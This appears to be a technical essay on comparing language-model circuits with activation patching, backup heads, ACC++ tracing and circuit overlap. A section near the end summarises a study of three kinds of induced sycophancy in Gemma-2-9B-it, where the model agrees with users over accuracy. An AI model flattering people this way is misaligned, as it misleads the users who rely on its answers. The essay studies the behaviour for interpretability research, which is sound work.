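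When s = 0.3, a researcher who gives each model its own prompts (r = 0) needs about 318 prompts per model. If both models get the same prompts and their scores correlate at r = 0.8, about 64 prompts are enough, because most of the variation comes from the prompts and cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's.

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many prompts. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level would give about seven false alarms even if the models were identical. Dividing the 5% by 144 to prevent this raises the requirement to about 790 prompts per model, or 160 if both models get the same prompts. A comparison that finds no gap should therefore report the smallest gap it could have detected. Even then, evidence that the weights match requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap is below a limit chosen in advance.

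### How much scores vary in practice

A standard deviation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately for each prompt and found that an edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. The same ratio would give head A's effect of 0.67 a standard deviation of about 0.33, though heads may vary more or less than edges do.

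The edge matters more on some prompts than on others. This variation is not measurement error, since patching the same prompt twice gives the same result. A difference in average weighting therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and the researcher has to use the same mix for both models.

Estimating patching effects from gradients adds error. When Méloux and colleagues replaced exact patching with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If that were true of head A, detecting the gap of 0.067 would take at least 1,570 prompts per model. More prompts would not remove bias, which arises because the estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. If that assumption fails by different amounts in the two models, the estimates will differ even where the true effects are equal.

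It therefore makes sense to use gradients to find candidate heads and exact patching to compare them. Exact patching takes a lot of compute only when there are many parts to test. Testing two heads on 64 shared prompts takes four runs per prompt (one clean, one corrupted and two patched), or 256 runs per model.

Turning the scores into a circuit makes the instability worse, because a small change in a score can move an edge across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and used EAP-IG to find a circuit each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Averaged over models and tasks, two circuits from the same model overlapped by only 0.56 with resampled prompts, compared with 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones.

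The settings matter even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the year-completion task, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts (a median instead of a sum) and what they patched in (activations from a corrupted prompt instead of an average). One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, and the reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared 3. The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts. Anyone who found circuits this different in two models would probably have reported a difference between the models.

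### Normalisation and the choice of measure

Normalised scores hide a difference in overall strength, as in the anchoring comparison by Owusu and colleagues. If training multiplies the outputs of both heads by 1.1, the total rises to 3.3, but their shares stay at 0.67 and 0.33. With the same bell curve as before, accuracy would rise from about 95% to nearly 97%.

Normalisation can also make an unchanged component appear to have changed. Suppose training increases only head A's effect, from 2.0 to 2.6. Head B still adds 1.0, but the total rises from 3.0 to 3.6, so B's share falls from 0.33 to 0.28. A researcher looking only at shares would conclude that training had weakened B. Reporting the raw effects alongside the shares prevents both mistakes if the two models have similar logit scales.

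Measures that saturate also distort effect sizes. The next table shows scores for the same two heads by logit difference and by the probability of "Mary", assuming the model can choose only between the two names. "Restoring" means denoising and "removing" means noising.

| Test and measure | A, first model | A, second model | B, first model | B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring or removing, logit difference | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
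| Restoring, probability | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Removing, probability | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Probability flattens out as it approaches 1, so the first head restored seems to account for most of the effect and the first head removed seems to account for little. In the first model, A scores 0.84 when restored and 0.49 when removed, even though the heads' contributions add. The gap between the models' scores for A shrinks to 0.05 in one patching direction and grows to 0.08 in the other.

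Accuracy would not differ between the models, because restoring either head alone puts "Mary" ahead in both. Heimersheim and Nanda give a real example from GPT-2 medium, which had to name the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They patched one layer at a time. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and did not change elsewhere, while its log probability levelled off after layer 17.

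### Backup components

Removing a component changes what later components do, and they often make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed.

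A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. These effects were strongest around the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes backup behaviour.

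Compensation on that scale would make a small difference in weighting much harder to detect, though the figure for a single head may differ because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. If later layers restore 70% of what head A contributes, removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.60 in the first model and 0.54 in the second. The gap between the models shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many prompts if the spread stays the same. If the second model restores only 65%, removing A lowers its logit difference by 0.63, and head A appears stronger in the second model even though it is weaker there.

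Whether backup components switch on when something breaks or are always at work makes a difference here. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are always at work. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution of 81 later units, mostly finer than a whole head or MLP layer. The contributions fitted a straight line:

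contribution = own part + slope × dose.

The dose is 1 when the core neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has the value from the matching statement of the opposite kind, and 0 halfway between. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of those. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which makes the unit appear to compensate for the loss.

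On this account, compensation is part of the model's ordinary weighting, and two models can differ in it. The account also implies that when a part is removed by setting it to zero, the strength of the intervention depends on the part's resting values. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. If the values are 3 and 2, setting it to zero is a dose of −5. Two models whose neurons have different resting values can therefore respond differently to zeroing even if their later layers are the same. By contrast, swapping in the value from the matching false statement always gives a dose of −1.

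The evidence for the linear relationship comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also checked the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test showed a linear relationship, and all seven had negative slopes.

Finding backup heads is easier for a researcher who already knows the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the known backup heads of the name-copying circuit after removing a chosen set of main heads. The method ranks a backup head above another head about 94% of the time when the right set is removed, but 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when it is replaced with a random set whose removal does similar damage. Adding four irrelevant heads to the right set lowers the figure from 94% to 74%.

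Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something living. After each model's circuit was removed, a second search with EAP-IG found almost nothing in any of the four models. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many edges.

### Components whose effects don't add

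Heads A and B were easy to compare because their effects add. In the AND and OR arrangements described earlier, the effect of one component depends on another, so patching can attribute a change in weighting to the wrong component or miss it.

In this example, two heads, A and B, each supply a signal of 3, and training weakens A's signal to 2.4. In the OR arrangement, a later component adds the two signals but caps the total at 3, so either head is enough. In the AND arrangement, the later component passes on the smaller signal, so it needs both heads. Each cell gives the effect on the logit difference before and after training.

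| Arrangement | Restoring A | Restoring B | Removing A | Removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 → 2.4 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2.4 | 3 → 3 |
| OR | 3 → 2.4 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.6 |
| AND | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 2.4 | 3 → 2.4 |

In the OR arrangement, removing heads suggests that B has become more important, although only A has changed. In the AND arrangement, restoring heads one at a time shows nothing, and removing them shows an equal change for both heads, so neither test identifies the head that training weakened.

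Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of the disagreement between the two directions. Removing a component from a clean run measures

effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction,

where the interaction is the amount by which the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. It is zero if the later layers respond in a straight line, and it tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

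The interaction can be larger than the effect a researcher wants to measure. In the name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small, one of the main heads that copy the name (layer 9, head 9) has an effect of 2.575 when measured by restoring and 0.294 when measured by removing. It ranks first among the 144 heads by restoring and twelfth by removing. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by restoring, but between 15th and 128th by removing. Restoring, however, shows almost no effect for most of the early heads that detect the repeated name, because their output is useful only if later heads are also processing the clean prompt.

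How much the two directions disagree depends on the prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names to make the corrupted prompt, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. But swapping names doesn't solve the problem, because both prompts then contain a repeated name, so patching reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. One of those heads ranks second by removal with unrelated names but falls outside the top 26 with swapped names.

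In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort edges into types using the disagreement between two circuits of equal size, one found by removing edges and the other by restoring them. Edges found only by removing are AND edges, those found only by restoring are OR edges, and those found both ways are additive. They tested this classification on the name-copying task in GPT-2 small by deleting one or two edges into the same component. Deleting one AND edge did about as much damage as deleting two, deleting one OR edge did little, and deleting two additive edges did much more damage than deleting one.

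The type of arrangement also affects what each search method finds. A method that removes edges one at a time, such as ACDC, keeps only one edge of an OR arrangement, and which one it keeps depends on the search order. It could therefore find a different head in each of two models that have the same pair of interchangeable heads. Gradient methods that estimate the effect of removal miss the OR arrangement completely, because a small change in either head has no effect at the clean input.

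Chen and colleagues also found that additive edges contribute considerably more to the output than the other two types. This is encouraging because patching in either direction can measure a change in an additive edge. A researcher can check for additivity by patching in both directions. If the two effects agree in both models, a gap between the models is probably a difference in weighting.

When the two effects disagree, the AND and OR labels may be too simple to explain why. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave most like the main name-copying heads have about the same effect whether or not the main heads are working. Another head in the backup group (layer 11, head 2) lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the main heads are gone. Comparing single-head scores between two models would miss a change in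 how a head's effect depends on the main heads.

### When relative strength decides the answer

Small differences in weighting matter most when a model has two ways of reaching an answer and they disagree. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such disagreements in *Stochastic Chameleons* by putting an irrelevant sentence before a factual question. Llama-3 8B normally completes "The original language of *A Secret* was" with "French". After a sentence saying that Honda makes the Honda Civic, it answers "Japanese".

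Cheng and colleagues used activation patching and attention knockout (blocking what selected heads attend to) to identify two pathways, one that produces an answer from the question and one that draws on the irrelevant sentence. Both are present whichever answer the model gives, and their relative strength determines that answer. Knocking out the main heads of the second pathway can change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French".

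Suppose the first pathway adds 2.0 to the logit of "French" and the second adds 1.8 to the logit of "Japanese", so the model answers "French". Strengthening the second pathway by 15% raises its contribution to 2.07 and changes the answer to "Japanese", but the list of components stays the same. Cheng and colleagues compared prompts within each model, so they did not show that two models differ in this way. Their figures do suggest that many answers could change like this, because the top three candidates included at least one from each pathway for 43% of the prompts in Llama-3.

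Average accuracy is a poor guide to changes of this kind. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered Llama-3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. In Mistral, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%, and 48% of the answers changed.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of strength more directly in *Failure by Interference*. They studied why seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, make mistakes when closing parentheses in code. Given an expression with three open parentheses, for example, the model should produce the single token for three closing ones. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two parentheses, but most did badly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

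Rai and colleagues looked at which of the four possible tokens each head and neuron favoured through its direct contribution to the logits. Most were reliable for only one of the four cases and added noise in the others. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b raises the logits for three and four parentheses together, so it can't help choose between them. A few components were much more reliable. A single head in CodeLlama-7b (layer 30, head 0) favoured the right token almost every time, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones.

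To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2.0 and left everything else unchanged. This raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. On arithmetic problems, it improved one model by about 20 percentage points. Changing only the strength of existing components can therefore make a failing model succeed, although doubling a head's output is a much larger change than the difference between the two invented models. Their measurements also leave out components that affect the output only through later components.

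A researcher could test a suspected weighting difference between two models by scaling the outputs of individual heads. In the first invented model, they would multiply head A's output by 0.9 and head B's by 1.2, then check whether the model behaves like the second one. Ordinary prompts can't test this, since the total is 3.0 with or without the change. The researcher would need prompts that activate only one of the heads. They would also need a control that scales the heads in the opposite direction, because strengthening and weakening the same heads both raised the score of Park and colleagues' mathematics model.

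## Can patching whole components detect a difference that appears only in some contexts?

Patching whole components can detect a difference that appears only in some contexts, as long as the researcher scores each context separately and the signals inside each component don't cancel. An average over prompts can hide effects that have opposite signs in different contexts, and a head's total effect can hide opposing signals within the head.

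### Averaging over prompts

Suppose half of the test prompts are short and half contain a long aside. In the first model, restoring a certain head does not change the logit difference. In the second model, restoring the same head raises the logit difference by 0.3 on short prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on prompts with an aside.

| Prompts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | +0.3 |
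| Long aside | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who looks only at the averages will find no difference, however many prompts the test contains. But the scores are more spread out in the second model. If the standard deviation within each context is 0.3, the standard deviation over all prompts is 0.3 in the first model and √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, in the second. The larger spread suggests that the head's effect depends on something, but the researcher has to sort the prompts to find out what.

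Gaps in different contexts probably rarely cancel exactly, but averaging commonly dilutes a gap that appears in only some of them. If a gap of size d appears in a share p of the prompts, the average gap is p × d, and the number of prompts needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/p². In the earlier example, 64 shared prompts were enough to detect a gap of 0.067 between two models. If that gap appears on only one prompt in seven, a test that averages over all prompts needs about 3,100 of them. A researcher who knows which context to look at needs about 450, enough for 64 to come from that context.

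Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, sorted addition problems by the number of digits in each number before patching Gemma-2-2b. Numbers of one to eight digits gave them 64 classes, such as a three-digit number plus a six-digit one. For each class, they took 1,000 pairs of problems, restored one attention head at a time and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

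The scores formed different patterns in different classes. When both numbers had the same number of digits, most of the influential heads were in layers 14–17. When one of the numbers had a single digit, influence peaked once in the early layers and again in the later layers. For the remaining problems, influence was spread through the model. A few heads, including one in the first layer, mattered in every class. Whole-component patching revealed this dependence on context once the prompts were sorted into classes. Averaging over all 64 classes would have blended the patterns into a single circuit.

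Sun and colleagues interpret the patterns as different algorithms, but a pattern of head scores doesn't show what the heads compute. They also measured effects as probabilities, which distort effect sizes, and the model is less accurate on longer numbers. They patched only attention heads, assuming that MLP layers mainly retrieve facts. If an MLP layer handled long numbers differently, they would have seen only its effects on later heads.

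### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, developed this approach into a general measure. Instead of deciding whether each edge belongs to the circuit, he keeps a score for every edge e:

c(e) = average of [performance measure with e patched − performance measure with e intact].

He computes these scores separately for each subtask, then takes the rank correlation between the scores of two subtasks. A model is circuit-stable on a task if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the average correlation between subtasks is above a chosen threshold. Because only the order of the scores counts, doubling every edge's effect in one subtask would leave the correlation unchanged.

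Sun applied the measure to the same 64 classes of addition in Gemma-2-2b, which has more than 79,000 edges. Treating two classes as equivalent if their scores correlated at 0.6 or more gave roughly five clusters:

- both numbers have the same number of digits
- the numbers differ by one digit in length
- the second number has a single digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer.

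At a threshold of 0.4, all the classes formed one cluster, and the number of clusters approached 64 as the threshold approached 1. We therefore can't tell from these data how many addition circuits the model has, but we can tell which classes differ most. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.53, problems with a longer first number separated from those with a longer second number. A general method for addition would treat the two alike, since the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Gemma's accuracy also depended on the order, differing by more than 20% between some mirrored classes.

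A model should sometimes use different circuits in different contexts. Sun tested phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions made of "True", "False" and operators such as "not". If "not" is the only operator, adding parentheses never changes the answer, but adding them changed the circuit, and performance fell by 40%. With "and" included, parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so a model ought to process expressions with and without them differently. The circuits again differed, but performance held steady.

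Claims of context dependence also need a baseline, because scores vary between samples from the same context. In another experiment, Sun randomly split a set of true-or-false questions about sport into five parts, so only sampling could make the circuits differ. The correlations between the parts were higher when two larger models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, so sampling alone had lowered the correlations for direct answers. We can therefore conclude that two subtasks use different circuits only if their correlation is clearly lower than the correlation between random halves of one subtask.

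Sun compared subtasks within a model, but researchers could also use his measure to compare models whose heads don't correspond. They would calculate the 64-by-64 table of correlations for each model and check whether the tables match. If one model treated 12 + 345 and 345 + 12 alike and the other didn't, the tables would differ. Matching tables would be weaker evidence than differing ones, since two models could divide the problems in the same way and still solve them differently. But a difference wouldn't be conclusive either because, as Sun acknowledges, different circuits may carry out the same algorithm.

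### Opposing signals inside one head

Sorting prompts doesn't help when effects cancel within each prompt. Suppose the same head in two models increases the lead of "Mary" because John's name is repeated, and reduces it because Mary's name is far from the end of the prompt.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the repetition | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Effect of the distance | −0.1 | −1.0 |
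| Whole head, Mary far from the end | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Whole head, Mary near the end | +0.5 | +1.4 |

The two models differ in weighting, but this affects the output only in some contexts. When Mary is far from the end, patching the whole head has an effect of 0.4 in both models. If Mary is near the end in one prompt out of ten, the average effects are 0.41 and 0.50. This gap of 0.09 is a tenth of the gap on the prompts where the models differ. If Mary is never near the end in the test prompts, the average effects are identical.

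To find the difference with whole-head patching, a researcher would have to guess that distance matters and write prompts without it. Path patching and subspace patching instead divide the head's signals into smaller parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which divides the signals by both connection and direction and produces a separate circuit for each prompt.

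### How ACC++ works

Attention-causal communication (ACC) is a method for finding the signals that make a head attend to one position rather than another. It needs a single run of the model on one prompt, with no corrupted prompt and no patching.

A head at position d gives every position s up to and including its own a score:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s.

Here x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, the product of two learned weight matrices. For models with bias terms or rotary position encoding, ACC++ first adjusts the vectors so that the same formula holds. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The tracing has five steps.

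1. Divide the matrix into directions. Singular value decomposition rewrites Ω as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each term adds σₖ(x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s) to the score, so it raises the score when the vector at d points along uₖ and the vector at s points along vₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these terms.
2. Divide the input by source. ACC++ takes each contribution to x_d (the token's initial vector and every earlier component's output) and projects it onto each uₖ. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. It does the same for the source positions, using vₖ.
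3. Score the candidates. ACC++ estimates how much each one contributes to the attention weight after softmax, using integrated gradients, the averaging technique that EAP-IG also uses.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the highest score, and recalculate the attention weight after each removal. Stop when the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that the head's attention depends on.
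5. Repeat the process for every attention head that supplied one of those signals, and continue back through the model. The tracing starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the answer.

Scoring after softmax matters because each position's attention weight depends on the scores of all the positions. Suppose a head can attend to 15 positions, and the score is 4 for "Mary" and 0 for everything else. The attention weight on "Mary" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 14), or 0.80. Removing a candidate that adds 2 to every position's score doesn't change the weights, because all the scores fall equally. Removing a candidate that adds 3 to the score for "Mary" alone lowers that score to 1 and the weight to 0.163. The threshold for the name-copying task is 2.5 divided by the number of positions, here 0.167, so ACC++ would stop after removing this one signal. Its predecessor, ACC, estimated effects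 with a linear approximation, which brought irrelevant components into the circuit.

For the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for ACC. Most signals use only one direction. Removing some of these signals changed the model's performance much more than removing random signals did, even though the residual stream barely changed.

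### One head with different inputs

The name-copying task has two versions that differ in the order of the names. In the usual prompt, the right answer is Mary, who comes first in "When Mary and John" and second in "When John and Mary". The experiment combined the two orders with 15 wordings and used 100 prompts for each combination, or 3,000 in all. It traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by overlap.

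In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, so a single circuit averaged over both orders would mix the two. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by name order, but several clusters included different orders and wordings. Because the contexts that matter differ between models, sorting prompts to reveal context dependence in GPT-2 small could fail to reveal it in Pythia-160M.

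The circuits clustered more clearly by template when they were described in finer parts. GPT-2 small has 156 components, 10,296 edges leading into its attention heads, and 658,944 combinations of one of those edges with a direction. Circuits described by their components separated least well, and those described by combinations of edges and directions separated best.

The most striking case is layer 9, head 9 of GPT-2 small. It copies the name for both name orders, so a list of components would show no difference. The paper compared the head's inputs by taking the most typical circuit from each cluster, adding up the signals entering the head, and computing the cosine similarity of the totals (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones). The similarity was negative for signals at the position the head attends from and close to zero for signals at the positions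 it attends to.

The signals also seem to have different meanings. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair. Layer 8, head 6 writes a signal at the final "to" that matches this mark, so the copying head attends to the name. When the right name comes first, the copying head relies instead on more general signs of parallel or repeated structure.

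The attention score multiplies a signal at one position by a signal at the other, so reversing the sign of both leaves the score unchanged, just as −2 × −3 equals 2 × 3. A negative similarity therefore doesn't mean that the head does the opposite job. Here the second similarity was near zero, so the two orders involve different signals rather than a simple reversal.

The evidence about this head comes from just two prompts, one typical of each cluster, and these differed in wording as well as name order. Adding up the signals that enter a head could also cancel opposing ones. The evidence that name order affects the circuit as a whole is much stronger, because it comes from clustering all the traced prompts.

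Comparing components can also make circuits look more different than they are. Layer 3, head 2 in one of the typical circuits receives nearly the same signals as layer 4, head 7 in the other. The two heads may do the same job, but they would count as different in a list of components.

A small change of wording can also alter how a model uses a head. One prompt given to Pythia describes two people "working at" a place, and another describes them "commuting to" it, which adds an extra "to". Layer 4, head 5 helps to track the repeated name in both prompts' circuits. In the second prompt's circuit, it is also active at the final "to", where it appears to mark that this "to" introduces the recipient. A researcher who checked only whether each circuit contains the head would miss this additional use.

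The paper also traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, which suggests that the model uses some signals in every language and others in only one. Gemma-2 2B also reused components, but its circuits clustered only by language.

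In both models, the circuits differed more between languages with more distant grammar or ancestry. For mGPT, the correlations were 0.83 for grammar and 0.88 for ancestry, but four languages give only six pairs to compare. Related languages also share more words and word fragments, so similar inputs alone could make the signals more similar.

### What ACC++ leaves out

ACC++ explains where a head attends but not what it copies from there. Heads in two models could attend to the same name for the same reasons but copy different information about it. ACC++ can also find that an MLP layer supplied a signal, but it doesn't trace what made the layer produce that signal.

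The paper's threshold is a rule of thumb, chosen by plotting attention weights and looking for the point that separates ordinary weights from unusually large ones. A lower threshold produces a larger circuit.

Many signals also have no clear meaning. To interpret them, one language model wrote a short description of each signal from 40 passages where the signal was strong. A second model then tried to use that description to tell 20 of those passages from 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for those 20 passages than for the random ones.

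| Model | Share of signals judged interpretable | Median accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so even a signal that passes may have a vague or partly wrong description. The share is also lowest in the largest model. A researcher can still compare the directions and effects of signals that have no description, but can't say what the difference between those signals means.

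### Shared heads in three kinds of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found that the same heads can take part in different computations. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model, 948 situations involving social pressure, and used persona prompts to make it agree for three reasons: to preserve harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. A neutral persona served as the baseline.

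The answers were hard to tell apart. A language model judge, choosing among these four personas and one that resisted sycophancy, identified the right persona from the text 57.8% of the time. For the conflict-avoiding persona, it was right only 18.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. But from layer 14 onwards, a linear classifier could identify the persona from the model's activations every time.

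Each persona has its own prompt, so classification may be perfect simply because the activations reflect which prompt the model read. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the persona prompts and used situations that put the model under different kinds of pressure. The classifier still reached 96.7% at layer 18, though they acknowledge that it may be relying on regularities in the text of the situations.

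Jain and colleagues set each of 96 heads in six layers to zero and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. For 26 heads, the effect in the harmony mode was more than 1.5 times the average effect in the other two modes. No head was selective for the approval mode or the conflict-avoiding mode, so someone comparing components would probably conclude that these two modes use the same circuit.

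Some of the 26 heads may stand out only because removing almost any head disturbs the harmony mode more than the other modes. The study lists detailed results for six heads in layer 22, and all six had their largest effect in the harmony mode, including two that it describes as shared by all three modes. If this pattern holds for most heads, a ratio above 1.5 doesn't show that a head has a special role in the harmony mode.

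The results for activations were different. In each situation, Jain and colleagues subtracted the neutral persona's activation from each mode's, leaving only the shift that the mode caused. They then found the 50 main directions of each mode's shift at layer 18 and counted how many were nearly the same for each pair of modes.

| Pair of modes | Directions nearly in common, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Harmony and conflict avoidance | 17 |
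| Harmony and approval | 13 |
| Approval and conflict avoidance | 8 |

The strongest directions were almost the same in all three modes, and the modes differed in the weaker ones. The approval and conflict-avoiding modes, which had no selective heads to distinguish them, shared the fewest directions.

It is less certain that these directions control the behaviour. Adding the approval mode's top eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the mode's effect on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The averages for the harmony and conflict-avoiding modes were 86% and 40%, but their standard deviations were about 230 points, so the result for any one situation was very unpredictable. Removing the top 32 directions from a run in any of the three modes had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output. The model evidently carries much of the same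 information elsewhere.

The pathway also varied with the type of pressure. The heads associated with the harmony mode were most active in emotional, personal situations, while the mode's directions mattered most under pressure from a group. Someone who tested only one type of pressure could misjudge how much the heads or directions matter.

In all three modes, layer 26, head 12 shifted its attention more than any other head, but removing it barely changed the output. Using ACC++ to explain why a head attends somewhere is therefore not enough to explain a behaviour. Researchers also need a separate intervention to test whether the attention affects the output.

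Jain and colleagues point out that two models with the same sycophancy score could be agreeing with users for different reasons. Their experiment compares modes within one model, so it shows what such a difference might look like but not whether two real models differ this way.

### Using ACC++ to compare two models

The ACC++ experiments also compare prompts within one model, where each head's directions stay the same from prompt to prompt, but training can change them. Suppose a head's two strongest directions have singular values of 5.0 and 4.9, and fine-tuning changes these to 4.9 and 5.0. The directions swap ranks, so a researcher who matched them by rank would conclude that the head uses different signals, although hardly anything has changed. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can also rotate the two directions by a large angle. A researcher comparing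 a model with its fine-tuned version could avoid both problems by measuring the signals in both models along the original model's directions.

Separately trained models have no common directions to compare. Researchers could compare each signal's contribution to the attention score if the models differed only by a rotation of the residual stream, because that would rotate the directions uₖ and vₖ but leave the contributions unchanged. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and researchers would still have to work out which heads correspond.

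A comparison of two models should also run both on the same prompts, including those that only one of them answers correctly. The name-copying experiment traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. Applying that rule to two models would exclude every prompt that one gets right and the other gets wrong, which is where a context-dependent difference is most likely to show.

The researcher would also need to know how much two circuits differ for unimportant reasons. One useful baseline is the typical distance between circuits for similar prompts within one model. Another is the distance between the circuits of two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data in different random orders. Recording the size of each signal's contribution, rather than only whether it passed the threshold, would help prevent a small change in weighting from looking like a new signal.

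Finally, the researcher would remove the same signal from both models and measure the effect on the answer. In the invented pair of heads, patching the whole head had an effect of 0.4 in both models. If the distance signal acts through attention and ACC++ can isolate it, removing it on the same prompts would raise the lead of "Mary" by 0.1 in the first model and 1.0 in the second.

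## What does the overlap between two circuits show?

The overlap between two circuits shows how often a search picked the same parts, but not whether the circuits compute a behaviour in the same way. Three searches of one model can return circuits that share only about a quarter of their edges yet perform alike, while circuits for unrelated tasks can consist largely of the same components.

### Measuring overlap

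The usual measure is Jaccard overlap (J), the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Méloux and colleagues used it in their resampling experiment. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50. Together they contain 150 distinct edges, so J is 50 / 150, or 0.33, even though each circuit shares half of its edges with the other. A difference in size also lowers J. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, J is only 0.5.

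The overlap expected by chance depends on how much of the graph the circuits take up. Two random circuits overlap by 0.33 on average if each contains half of the edges, but by less than 0.03 if each contains 5%. An observed overlap of 0.33 would therefore be at chance level for the larger circuits and more than ten times chance level for the smaller ones.

### One task with rare and common words

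Makou and colleagues tested whether low overlap indicates different computation. They kept the model and the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt starts with five words and a target word, followed by ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should then predict the target word. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five words.

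All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, centred on about 2, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens of the models' training text. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across the bands. In a control condition, prompts mixed words from all four bands in proportion to how often each word occurs in the training text.

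They drew three separate samples of words for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on each sample. Doing this in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band. Pythia-70M got between 30% and 67% right, so its results are harder to interpret.

The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits were also bigger for the rarest words than for the most common ones, averaging 2,567 edges compared with 2,024 in Pythia-1.4B.

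But the gap between frequency bands was much smaller than the variation within each band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three extractions, although the model, the task and the frequency of the words were the same each time. The three circuits still worked about as well on one another's prompts as on their own. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from its band was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own sample.

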